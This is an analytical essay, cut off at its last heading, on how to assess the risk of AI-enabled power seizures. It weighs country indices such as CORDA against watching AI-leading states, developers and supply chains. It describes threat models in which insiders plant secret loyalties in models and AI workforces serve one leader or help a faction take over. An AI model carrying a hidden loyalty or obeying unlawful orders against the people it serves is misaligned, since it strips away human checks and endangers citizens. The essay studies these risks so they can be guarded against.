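# Whether the nation-state is the right unit for assessing AI power-seizure risk

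## What is being assessed, and what a unit of assessment is

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let a small group seize power over a country, because AI systems could do work that plotters have always needed soldiers, officials and other willing people to do. Researchers have begun to estimate how vulnerable different countries are to this, much as political scientists estimate the risk of an ordinary coup. Any such estimate needs a unit of assessment, meaning the kind of thing being scored or reviewed. A country is the obvious choice, though less so when its government relies on AI from abroad.

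GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that uses the British government's website to answer questions, is a small and so far harmless example. Its language model comes from Anthropic, an American AI company, and runs on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, according to the technical record published by DSIT, the British technology ministry. Anthropic has also worked with the ministry on an assistant meant to guide people through government processes, starting with finding a job.

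Suppose a government went much further and ran its ministries this way. A foreign company's model, running in a data centre owned by a second company, drafts orders, pays benefits and assigns police patrols. Someone at the developer has altered the model so that it will serve one person in a crisis. The people in danger live in the country that bought the model, where the courts and army may work well, but the alteration happened at a company in another country. The data centre's owner might be able to cut the model off, but has no reason to suspect anything. Whose risk score should include this danger?

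Better contracts would not solve the problem. DSIT has a private copy of the model, which keeps its data confidential by limiting access to people who can use the government's account, but the ministry still cannot tell from this what dispositions the developer trained into the model. Dependence on outside suppliers is also common. The Next Web (2026) reported that 95% of British central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud services in 2023/24. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Rewiring the state* (2026), called dependence on overseas technology providers "a weakness for adversaries to exploit".

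### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

A power seizure occurs when a person or small group without legitimate authority takes lasting, unchecked control of one or more states. Most existing research concerns a narrower event, the coup. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compared fourteen earlier sources and defined a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive. Many scholars now use this definition, which does not require any deaths. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed.

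The plotters must belong to the state apparatus, though foreigners may help them. Powell and Thyne count the Iranian coup of 1953 because Iranians overthrew Prime Minister Mosaddeq, even though it was unlikely to have happened without the CIA. They leave out the fall of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979 because the Tanzanian army brought it about. When they checked the events in older datasets, they removed 18 as the work of foreign governments or mercenaries. By the same rule, a company that took over a government through its software would not have carried out a coup unless officials or officers of that government led the attempt.

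A self-coup, or *autogolpe*, is a power seizure by someone who already heads the government. Powell and Thyne also excluded 52 of these. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) compiled a separate dataset of 147 verified self-coups between 1950 and 2022, counting only rapid and illegal moves by sitting leaders against the institutions that check their power. In Peru in 1992, for example, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress while soldiers patrolled Lima. According to TheCollector's *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed*, David Pion-Berlin and his co-authors use a broader definition that includes cases in which a leader coercively interferes with another branch of government without shutting it.

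Democratic backsliding is slower. An elected government weakens the courts, the legislature and the elections that could remove it, often through steps that are each legal or nearly so. The dataset article *Incumbent takeovers* gives Viktor Orbán's expansion of power in Hungary as an example. Backsliding ends in a self-coup if the last effective check disappears, though it can be hard to say on which day that happened. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, makes this point in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. His best example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century that most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020.

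An AI-enabled coup is a power seizure in which AI does work that used to need many cooperating people. Officers, a president or a company could carry one out, so the term covers more than "coup" does in Powell and Thyne's data. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, is broader still and covers any outcome in which AI lets a few actors disempower a majority of people in a way that nobody can contest or reverse. Economic dominance could be enough, even if no government fell.

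### Three risk factors, and who would have to act

What AI would change depends on what plotters need other people for. Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Most soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so the plotters seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, occupy a few important buildings and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest do not know what their colleagues think.

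Holding on to power takes more help than seizing it. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. A leader attempting a self-coup likewise depends on officials, police and party supporters, and has to offer them some justification. Any of these people may refuse to help, but AI systems good enough to replace them might not.

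*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors. Its argument concerns systems that outperform top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyberattack, rather than systems like website assistants, which don't give anyone that kind of power.

One risk factor is an AI workforce loyal to the leader of an institution. The person who creates it would most plausibly be a head of government, who orders that the systems replacing soldiers and civil servants take instructions from the leader alone. Such an order could be legal. Davidson thinks current American law might permit programming military robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief. The leader is inside the country at risk, but if that country imports its AI, the leader may also need a foreign supplier to build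 in the loyalty, or at least to tolerate it. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, would remove that need.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Someone with access to the system's training has to put it there. That could be a chief executive or a few senior engineers at the developer, or an intruder who has broken into the developer for a foreign intelligence service. The government that later installs the system may not know about it. Not every system has to carry the loyalty. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that 10% of an automated army would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

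The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, which would let a few people out-plan everyone who might resist them. These people would be the heads of a project that develops frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time), who could keep a system to themselves, or officials of the state where the project is located, who could take it over. Stead and Hobbs describe several routes to such a position. A company or country may build up its lead gradually or gain one suddenly if its AI begins to improve itself, or somebody may get control of an existing system by hacking, law or force. In each case, the actors have to be close to frontier AI or able to break into it, which at present points chiefly to the United States and China, though their target could be anywhere.

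### Four meanings of "unit"

People who disagree about the right unit may mean different things by "unit": the place where somebody seizes power, the actor who seizes it, the place where the means of seizing it are held, or the body able to prevent the seizure. The table applies these meanings to an ordinary military coup and to two of the cases above.

| | Ordinary military coup | Self-coup with imported AI | Secret loyalty planted at a foreign developer |
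|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the seizure | The country | The country | Any country that has given the model enough power |
| Actor | Officers of its army | Its head of government | Insiders at the developer, or an intruder |
| Place of the means | Its barracks and armouries | Data centres at home or abroad | The developer's offices, then every data centre that runs the model |
| Body able to prevent it | Its loyal troops and its government | Its courts and legislature, and perhaps the suppliers | The developer and its home state, and the buyer if it can test the model |

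In an ordinary coup, all four entries lie inside one country, so an analyst who scores that country covers them all without having to choose among them. Iran in 1953 fits this pattern less well because part of the impetus came from Washington, but the men who removed Mosaddeq were in Tehran.

When a country imports its AI, the place where power is seized, the actor, the means and the power to prevent the seizure are no longer all in one country. In a self-coup, the place and the actor stay together, but the means may be abroad, along with some of the power to prevent the seizure. In the secret loyalty case, nearly all of these are separated. A score for the place would then measure how much its citizens stand to lose without identifying which building an inspector should visit.

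### Why the country-year suited ordinary coups

Political scientists built their coup forecasts on the country-year, meaning one country in one year. Each country-year is a row in a dataset that records facts about the country, such as its income, type of government and recent coups, and whether a coup took place that year. A statistical model uses thousands of these rows to estimate *p*(*i*, *t*), the probability of a coup in country *i* in year *t*, given the recorded facts about that country. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018) has this form, with counts of coups and thwarted plots for each "year of record".

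The format suited coups. The plotters, their weapons and their victims were all in country *i*, so the relevant facts were about country *i*, and governments and international bodies already published many of them every year. A successful coup was also easy to date. And because coups are rare, researchers needed many rows to learn anything. Powell and Thyne counted almost three dozen in the decade to 2010, which across about 190 countries is fewer than two for every hundred country-years.

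Some events are hard to date or classify. Backsliding has no clear date, and the CSP codebook does not count self-coups or the removal of leaders by foreign forces as coups. Researchers can record who acted, as the Cline Center at the University of Illinois does by noting whether soldiers, rebels or others began each coup. But the actor is then only a feature of an event in a country and receives no score of its own.

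AI supply creates a harder statistical problem. If thirty governments install the same model, one act of tampering at the developer raises the risk for all thirty countries at once, even if nothing in their rows of the dataset has changed. The probability for country *i* then depends on the security of a company in country *j*. An analyst could add a column for dependence on foreign AI, which would help, but filling it in would still require a separate judgement about the supplier.

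### The layers of AI supply and the four candidates

Between a government and the AI it uses there are several layers of supply.

- Chip companies design and make the specialised processors, and Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the market at 83% by value in early 2026 and TSMC's share of the most advanced manufacturing, in Taiwan, at around 90%.
- A data centre houses the chips and supplies them with power, on the territory of a host state whose police can enter the building.
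- A cloud operator, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, rents out computing on those machines and can suspend a customer's account.
- A model developer trains the AI system and has the best opportunity to shape, or to corrupt, what it will do.
- The user, such as a ministry, gives the system its instructions and connects it to files, payments or weapons.

One company may occupy several layers, and the layers may lie in several countries. Governments have begun to notice that this can leave them dependent on other countries. In July 2026, the same Commons committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, eWeek reported in *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

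There are four serious candidates for the unit of assessment. The first is every country, the unit used by an existing pilot index, which starts from the places where people could lose their freedom. The second is the small group of AI-leading states, where developers build frontier AI and governments could commandeer it. The third is the AI company, whose staff could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system or keep a powerful one to themselves. The fourth is the supply relation, the chain of control that runs from chips and data centres through the cloud operator and the developer to the government that gives the orders.

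## The case for scoring every country

A person who seizes power gains control of a state, with its army, police, courts and treasury. These belong to one country even when the AI inside them comes from another. If someone at a foreign developer corrupts a model, the change is harmless until a government lets the model draft orders and assign police patrols, and each government decides this for itself. One may use the model only to answer questions about passports, while another connects it to its police force. An assessor therefore has to look at each country that uses the model to find out how much damage it could do there.

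The institutions that could stop a seizure are national too. A court can declare an order void, a legislature can cut off money, and officers can keep their troops in barracks, but only in their own country. How well these checks work varies widely. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, an analysis by four master's students at the London School of Economics, reports that over 90% of coups have taken place outside democracies. The most vulnerable governments are those that hold elections but rig them. The paper's explanation is that their voters can't remove a bad leader without the army's help, as voters in a full democracy can, and that they lack the surveillance and patronage that keep plotters from organising in a full autocracy.

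These differences might not survive powerful AI. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials would remove the people who might refuse to take part in a power seizure, in well-governed and badly governed countries alike. The best reply is that somebody in each country still has to approve the replacement. A legislature could require military robots to refuse unlawful orders from the president, or forbid the police to rely on a system that only the leader's office can instruct. Countries would then still differ, though partly in rules that today's democracy datasets do not record.

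### The data, and who can act on it

Those datasets are the practical argument for scoring countries. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, relies on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate political institutions. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes data on over 600 attributes of democracy, covering 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coups, failed attempts and conspiracies since 1945. Some sources, such as the indices described in International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026), also include uncertainty estimates, so that users can judge whether an apparent difference between two countries is meaningful. Frontier AI companies are too few and too young to have a comparable record.

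Measures of this kind can detect a sudden change in a country that develops frontier AI. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that the United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% within a year, moving the country from 20th to 51st out of 179. That decline is relevant to the risk of a self-coup in a leading AI state, and an audit of an AI model would not have detected it.

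Warnings about countries also reach institutions that can act on them. The CIA funds the Political Instability Task Force, which has commissioned global forecasts of irregular changes of leader. At the International Monetary Fund, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2025) estimated coup probabilities for all countries and drew lessons for the Fund's work with fragile states. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) examined the successful and attempted coups of 2025 in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin, separating structural causes from recent political developments and immediate triggers. In response to a warning, a government can strengthen its own courts, and foreign governments can offer help or threaten to suspend aid.

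Whether they do so because of a forecast is less certain. CoupCast, a project described in *Predicting Regime Change*, estimates each national leader's monthly risk of being overthrown. The nonprofit One Earth Future managed it from 2016 and handed it to a university in 2021, partly because the nonprofit's executive director had come to doubt that the predictions could affect policy much.

### What coup forecasts by country achieve

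The LSE students tested their models on 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. The best predictor was military influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next variable. A coup within the previous five years was associated with a rise of about ten percentage points in predicted risk, and falling electoral competition was also associated with higher risk. Economic growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own. Surprisingly, stronger judicial constraints on the executive were associated with a higher risk of a coup. The students suggest that rulers in some countries use the courts as a weapon, so an AI index that counts strong courts simply as a safeguard could mislead.

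One of the models compares each country with the past cases it most resembles. Nine of Burkina Faso's ten closest matches had gone on to have coups, and the model gave the country a high probability of a coup before it had one. The models entirely missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings two years later. The students say that a framework built on military influence and regime type cannot detect a crisis driven by political rhetoric and the erosion of electoral norms. The Cline Center classifies the Capitol assault as an attempted auto-coup, so a model that predicts military coups well may do badly at predicting power grabs by sitting leaders. That matters here because a head of government is also the person most likely to order an AI workforce loyal to one leader.

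The students also measured how far a country's risk had moved from its own historical average. Haiti's predicted probability in 2024 was about 0.3, which they call relatively low, but it was 1.57 standard deviations above Haiti's average, and by their account a coup followed within weeks. A literal 30% chance would be very high for such a rare event, so their figures are better read as a ranking of countries than as odds, and they call the framework a screening tool.

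The forecasts of the political scientists Andreas Beger and Michael Ward are more useful for measured accuracy. *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger 2017) scored 161 countries using facts such as the leader's time in office, the type of government, economic growth, infant mortality and access to mobile phones. Burundi ranked first, with a 12% chance of a coup attempt that year. The United States ranked 103rd, at about 2%, which Ward and Beger put down to its infant mortality being higher than in other developed countries. This is a reasonable way to forecast ordinary coups, but it includes no measure of who controls American AI.

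Beger and Ward tested the method behind their 2020 forecasts, published on the website Predictive Heuristics, against the years 2010 to 2019. Only 18 country-years in this test, or 1.2%, had a coup attempt. When events are this rare, the usual measures of success can be very misleading. The test period in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) had 8 irregular changes of leader in 3,772 country-months. The model classified 99.2% of the country-months correctly, but always predicting "no" would have been correct for 99.8%.

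Forecasters therefore use two other measures. AUC-ROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen case with a coup attempt as riskier than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) argues that this measure makes forecasts of rare events look better than they are, because it gives credit for the many easy cases in which nothing happened. AUC-PR ignores those cases. It is roughly the share of warnings that come true, averaged over shorter and longer lists of flagged countries. Guessing scores only the event's base rate.

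The table also includes V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, which used over 400 variables to predict whether each of 169 countries would drop a category within two years, for example from liberal to electoral democracy.

| Forecast, tested on the 2010s | Base rate | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR | AUC-PR compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any coup attempt (Predictive Heuristics) | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.047 | about 4 times |
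| Successful coup (Predictive Heuristics) | 0.7% | 0.78 | 0.043 | about 6 times |
| Drop in regime category (V-Dem) | about 4% | 0.85 | 0.45 | about 11 times |

The coup forecasts rank countries well, but on average fewer than one in twenty of the country-years they flagged had a coup attempt. Forecasts of democratic decline do much better, perhaps because decline tends to last several years, so one bad year is often followed by another. This is encouraging for a country index of AI risk, since one thing AI might help an incumbent do is slowly remove checks on their power.

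The timing of coups remains hard to predict. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) pointed out that the task force's forecast ranked Thailand fourth of 168 countries a month before its army took power in 2014. A revised version ranked it fifth but gave it a probability of only 6%. Human forecasters struggle too. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, 95 people put the chance of a successful coup anywhere on the continent within six months at 28% before soldiers took over Madagascar.

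The base rate of coups can also change. Ward and Beger wrote in 2017 that coups had been getting much rarer. Their test data for 2010 to 2019 contain ten country-years with a successful coup worldwide, while Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups in Africa alone between 2020 and 2025. If the rate can change this much without any new technology, a model trained on past coups could not predict how much AI would change it.

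A newer project, Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, comes closer to the kind of event that matters here because it forecasts self-coups separately from coups and popular uprisings. Its monthly forecasts cover all countries and draw on more than 230 years of history and over 2,000 regime changes. Forecasters can evidently use the country-year to assess power grabs by presidents as well as army plots, though they have no past AI-enabled coup to learn from.

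### The CORDA pilot index

In 2026 four researchers published a pilot index that applies the country-by-country format directly to AI. It gives each of 27 countries a CORDA score for its current vulnerability to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. A high score means low vulnerability. The researchers chose the countries for geographical and political variety and describe the work as an early version open to criticism.

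The group wants to measure countries because existing evaluations of AI risk mostly examine how a company is organised or what a model might do. They miss what happens when AI enters a political system that already has weaknesses. The same amount of synthetic news may do little harm in a country with trusted broadcasters and a great deal in one without them. The group also wants to measure exposure before the harm appears, because a country that slides into authoritarian rule with the help of AI may find it harder to return to democracy than countries did in the past.

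The index has five drivers, meaning conditions through which AI could push a state towards authoritarianism:

- Economic inequality grows when AI replaces workers. A government that no longer depends on taxing a broad workforce may come to resemble one that lives on oil revenue and can afford to ignore its citizens.
- The information environment deteriorates as synthetic content becomes hard to identify and propaganda can target small groups.
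- Elite defection covers the breakdown of the usual relations among powerful people, as a few winners accumulate most of the capital.
- State capacity erodes if AI develops faster than a government can regulate it and technology companies exploit the gaps.
- Polarisation rises when social media algorithms amplify outrage.

The researchers measured these with 117 indicators, 29 about AI and 88 about the general health of democracy. Denmark scored highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6. The ten highest-scoring countries were all liberal democracies. Polarisation was the weakest driver for every country in the top two thirds of the table but for almost none in the bottom third, where low totals came mainly from economic inequality and weak state capacity. The order depends somewhat on method, and another way of combining the drivers would move New Zealand from 10th to 19th.

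Liberal democracies score highest partly because of how the scoring was designed. Three quarters of the indicators measure democratic health without reference to AI. The researchers included them so that an authoritarian state would score lower than a democracy with the same AI capability, because a related case-study project had found that the dangerous level of AI varies by regime. As a result, a reader cannot tell from a total score how much of a country's vulnerability is new. China ranks at the bottom, as anyone who had seen an ordinary democracy ranking would expect. The 29 AI indicators contain the information that such a ranking lacks, and a version that reported them separately would be more useful.

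A CORDA score is not a probability either. Beger and Ward could compare their forecasts with a decade of coups and see how often they were wrong. Nobody can yet do this for CORDA, and if its authors are right that the damage may be hard to reverse, waiting for test cases would defeat the purpose of the index. The record of coup forecasting therefore supports using the country as the unit much more than it supports CORDA's particular scores.

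### Two omissions, and whether more indicators would fill them

The index leaves out AI inside the executive branch, as its authors acknowledge. They defined the erosion of state capacity as a failure to regulate companies, which does not cover a government that replaces its own officials with AI systems loyal to its leader. This is the index's largest gap for assessing power-seizure risk, because replacing officials in this way is much closer to a coup than failing to regulate companies is. Under the present definition, a president who built a large and competent AI bureaucracy answerable to nobody else might even raise the country's score for state capacity.

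The obvious reply is to add indicators, which the authors intend to work on. An assessor could ask what share of police and military work a government has automated, how many people must approve a change to the automated systems' instructions, whether courts and legislators can inspect the logs, and whether the law requires the systems to refuse illegal orders. These are all facts about a country, so the objection is not a reason to stop using the country as the unit. But the answers would be hard to get, because governments keep military systems secret. Those with the most to hide will disclose least, and CORDA does not mark a country down for missing data.

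The index also scores each country as if it had developed the AI it uses. Denmark's score of 86.2 measures Danish society and institutions, and would be the same whether Danish ministries used a Danish model or one from a careless foreign developer. A defender of the index could again propose adding a column, this time for the share of a government's important AI systems that come from foreign suppliers.

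Let *q* be the probability that someone has planted a secret loyalty in a model, and *e* the probability that such a loyalty would lead to a power seizure in a given country. The risk to that country by this route is *q* × *e*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *q* is 2%. Country A lets the model run its police and its payments, so *e* is 50% and the risk is 1%. Country B uses the same model only for advice, so *e* is 1% and the risk is 0.02%. A good country index could estimate *e*, and it would rank A and B correctly whatever the value of *q*. It would also show A's government how to reduce its risk by giving the model less power.

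Country C has the same institutions and level of dependence as A, but it buys from a developer with such poor security that *q* is 20%. C's risk is ten times A's, yet both have the same entry in the foreign dependence column. The column also would not change if a developer's security changed, even though this would alter the risk for all its customers at once.

Dependence on a foreign AI developer may raise a country's risk or lower it. It is a danger if the developer's staff plant a secret loyalty in the system, but it may protect the country if a president wants an AI workforce for a self-coup and the foreign company refuses to supply one. An index that always subtracted points for dependence would get the second case backwards. It would also subtract almost nothing from the United States, which makes its own frontier AI, even though an engineer at an American company could plant a loyalty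 in a system built for the American army.

An analyst could fix much of this by recording which supplier each government uses, foreign or domestic, and adding an estimate of *q* for that supplier. The table would still have one row per country, and a ministry could still use it to see where it had given a model too much power. But whoever estimated *q* would need access to a company that most of the governments in the table have no authority to inspect.

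## The case for watching a few AI-leading states

Together, the American and Chinese governments have authority over the companies that develop nearly all frontier AI. This suggests examining those two states closely and leaving most others aside. People who favour this approach needn't believe that either state is fragile.

### The argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Companies develop frontier AI in very few states.
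2. Anyone who seizes one of these states gains its AI.
3. That AI could help them extend their control to other countries.
4. Most of the expected harm from power seizures therefore comes from a few states, even if a seizure is unlikely in each of them.

Davidson has stated the third step most directly, suggesting that the best strategy for someone who wanted to take over the world might well begin with an AI-enabled coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads on superhuman AI.

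Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how control could spread from one country to the rest, though it discusses an AI project rather than a coup. Suppose a project is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The project has to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow, and the simplest choice is its own governing board. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough, the project will soon have far better systems than anyone else. It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent rivals from building anything similar. Someone who had seized the state running the project would inherit these advantages.

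This could happen only if AI progress were very fast, lasted a long time and needed little help from outsiders. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule these conditions out. Other countries could also threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, until the leading state shared its models. If progress is slower, competitors have time to catch up and the third step fails. A seizure in the United States would then mainly be a disaster for Americans. The fourth step would lose most of its force, but it would keep some because about a fifth of humanity lives in the United States and China.

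The second step is also weaker than it looks. A general who occupies the White House can't necessarily run a frontier model. The model's parameters are on company servers, and the engineers might delete them or refuse to help. For a while, the new ruler would depend on the people whom AI is supposed to make unnecessary. The step matters less if the plotters have the AI first. A president with a loyal AI workforce, or a company insider who has built a secret loyalty into the army's AI systems, would use AI to take the state. Such people are still most likely to be where companies develop frontier AI, so the same few states need watching in either case.

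### How concentrated frontier AI is

American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, according to a capabilities index from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Compute is distributed almost as unevenly, though the published figures measure different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where chips are, and separately estimates who owns them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts data centres, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) summarises that report's count of models.

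| Measure | United States | China | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute installed since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Location | Epoch AI |
| AI compute held by the five largest owners, end of 2025 | 71% | None of the five is Chinese | Ownership | Epoch AI |
| Data centres | 5,427 | Less than a tenth as many | Location (buildings, not capacity) | Stanford HAI |
| AI models | 50 | 30 | Developer's country | Caixin Global |

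The first two American figures are nearly equal, but they don't count the same chips. An American company's data centre in Malaysia raises the ownership figure but not the location figure. For someone who has just seized the United States, location matters first, because soldiers can enter a building in Tennessee more easily than one abroad. Ownership matters once the new ruler starts giving American companies orders about their machines overseas. Neither figure shows who uses the chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers rent them.

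China's share is the least certain number in the table. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate would make up about a third of China's compute. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put China's share of the world's large chip clusters at 15% in May 2025, but it used a different method, so the newer 10% doesn't show that China's share has fallen. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures of this kind as lower bounds.

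Even so, the gap in compute is very large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. No third country is close to either leader in training models. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, updated in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. The chart sorts models by the country associated with them, which may not be where the chips were.

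China is much closer in model quality. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the American frontier, meaning that an American model had reached the same score on a general index of ability 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The comparison covers only Chinese models with published parameters, so a closed Chinese model might be closer still.

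Estimates of the gap from earlier in the year were much larger. In April, CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Axios (2026), in *China just erased America's AI lead*, contrasted this result with the usual estimate of a six-to-twelve-month gap. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that by October Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on another general index, against 58 for the best American model. The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls among other pressures.

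General indices may also overstate Chinese models' strength in the abilities that plotters would want. British and American government testers found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well below the best models at cyberattack tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). All these comparisons are also limited to models that outsiders can test. A plotter at a developer would use its best unreleased model, and nobody outside the companies knows how far apart the unreleased models are.

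Three months is therefore a fair estimate of how far China's released models trail America's in late 2026. A ruler in Beijing could automate a ministry about as well as a ruler in Washington could have in September. But the ruler in Beijing would have roughly a seventh of the compute, and so could run only about a seventh as many copies of an equally demanding model. That matters a great deal if the copies are meant to replace an army or a civil service.

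### What a review of one state would examine

A detailed review could ask who has access to unreleased frontier models. Most countries have no company with such a model, so a country index would leave this question blank for almost all of them. In the United States, a review might list the people who have access. It would also need to establish how long they had the model before anyone else did, how much compute each of them could use, and whether anyone outside the group could read what they had asked it to do. A developer that shows a new model to government testers in its first week is much less worrying than one whose chief executive has a private version for six months.

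The reviewer would also look at AI in the armed forces and the executive branch. A country index could record what share of military work a government has automated, but that percentage would leave out details that matter in a coup, such as whether the automated tenth of an army guards a remote border or the capital. A reviewer with a security clearance could find out which units use which systems, and whether the president's office can instruct those systems outside the normal chain of command. The reviewer could even arrange an exercise in which an officer gives a system an unlawful order, to see whether it obeys.

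In a state where the developer is based, a reviewer can trace a model back to the people who trained it, which a foreign customer can't easily do. The legislature there could also compel the company to disclose who may change the model's instructions, whether one engineer can alter the training data without a second person's approval, and whether anyone independent has tested the military's version for secret loyalties.

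An outside researcher working from public data could do none of this. The work would need an institution with legal powers and access to secrets, and a government could hardly set one up for each of 190 countries. The institution would also have to report to someone other than the head of government, whom it might need to investigate.

### The United States and China as units

In the United States, "the state" is too broad a term for who controls frontier AI. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the frontier is mostly a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The government owns none of them. A president planning a self-coup would need at least one of these companies to cooperate, willingly or under coercion. A chief executive planning to seize power would have to hide the plan from the government. The two sides can therefore check each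 other, and a review of the United States would have to examine both, as well as the contracts and legal powers that connect them. A single score for the country would conceal the most dangerous possibility, that a president and a chief executive work together.

China has far more companies near the frontier. Gul describes dozens of them, including a food-delivery company and a university spin-off. The Communist Party can direct these companies, so for most purposes an assessor can treat the Chinese state and its AI companies as one unit instead of reviewing each company separately. Chinese law provides for party organisations inside companies, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. In 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. An insider at one company would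 also have trouble using its AI against the party, which could call on all the other companies.

However, that unit shouldn't be treated as a single person. In China, which came last in the CORDA index, one party already holds power, but a person or faction within it could still seize more. Even a dominant Chinese leader relies on army commanders, security officials and senior party members, some of whom could refuse an order or organise a replacement. An AI workforce loyal to the leader alone would remove that limit. A review of China would therefore examine whether one person or faction could use AI to escape the control of the rest of the party. It would also have to allow for the party's ignorance, since the party can give a company orders without knowing what its engineers have hidden in a model.

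### Which states belong on the list

Bank regulators already do something similar. Each year the Financial Stability Board, an international body, lists about thirty banks that need stricter supervision. It selects them by how much damage their failure would do rather than how likely they are to fail. A list of AI-leading states could follow the same principle, but it would need a rule for deciding which states to include.

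One possible rule is to watch a state if whoever controlled its government could, without another government's consent, build a model no more than twelve months behind the best or take one over from a developer. Downloading an open-weight model wouldn't count, because other countries can download it too, so it gives no lead. The United States clearly qualifies, and so does China.

Seizing Taiwan's government would not give someone a frontier model, despite TSMC's dominance in chip manufacturing. The new ruler could stop chip deliveries and slow down the next generation of models everywhere, but the chips already delivered would keep working. The same is true of the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

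Taiwan and the Netherlands also matter because they could restrain a leading state. The threat to withhold chip components that Forethought describes would have to come from countries like these. It would probably hurt China more than the United States, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. A government could keep a second, shorter review for such suppliers, asking whether they could and would cut off a state whose leader had seized power.

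It is less clear whether the Gulf states belong on the list. They host data centres for American companies, and they would qualify only if a local ruler could throw out the American operator and still use the models. Britain is a borderline case too. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a rule based on where researchers work would include Britain. But DeepMind's parent company is American, and a British government would probably need Washington's consent to get the model and enough compute to run it.

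The twelve-month limit is arbitrary, but a shorter one would make the list unstable. According to Epoch AI, China's lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. With a six-month limit, China would have been on the list at some times and off it at others. A three-month limit would have included China on 4 November 2026, when Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind, and removed it by 3 December, although nothing about Chinese politics had changed. A twelve-month limit would have kept China on the list except when the gap was widest. Dropping a state only after it had been more than a year behind for a full year could prevent even that exception.

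Read strictly, Davidson's argument justifies watching only the leading state. A Chinese faction that seized power would face an American government with better AI and much more compute, so it would struggle to extend its control worldwide. The case for including China is that a three-month lead is small and could disappear, and that a ruler with slightly older AI could still overpower countries that have no AI of their own.

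### Whether two reviews allow a comparison

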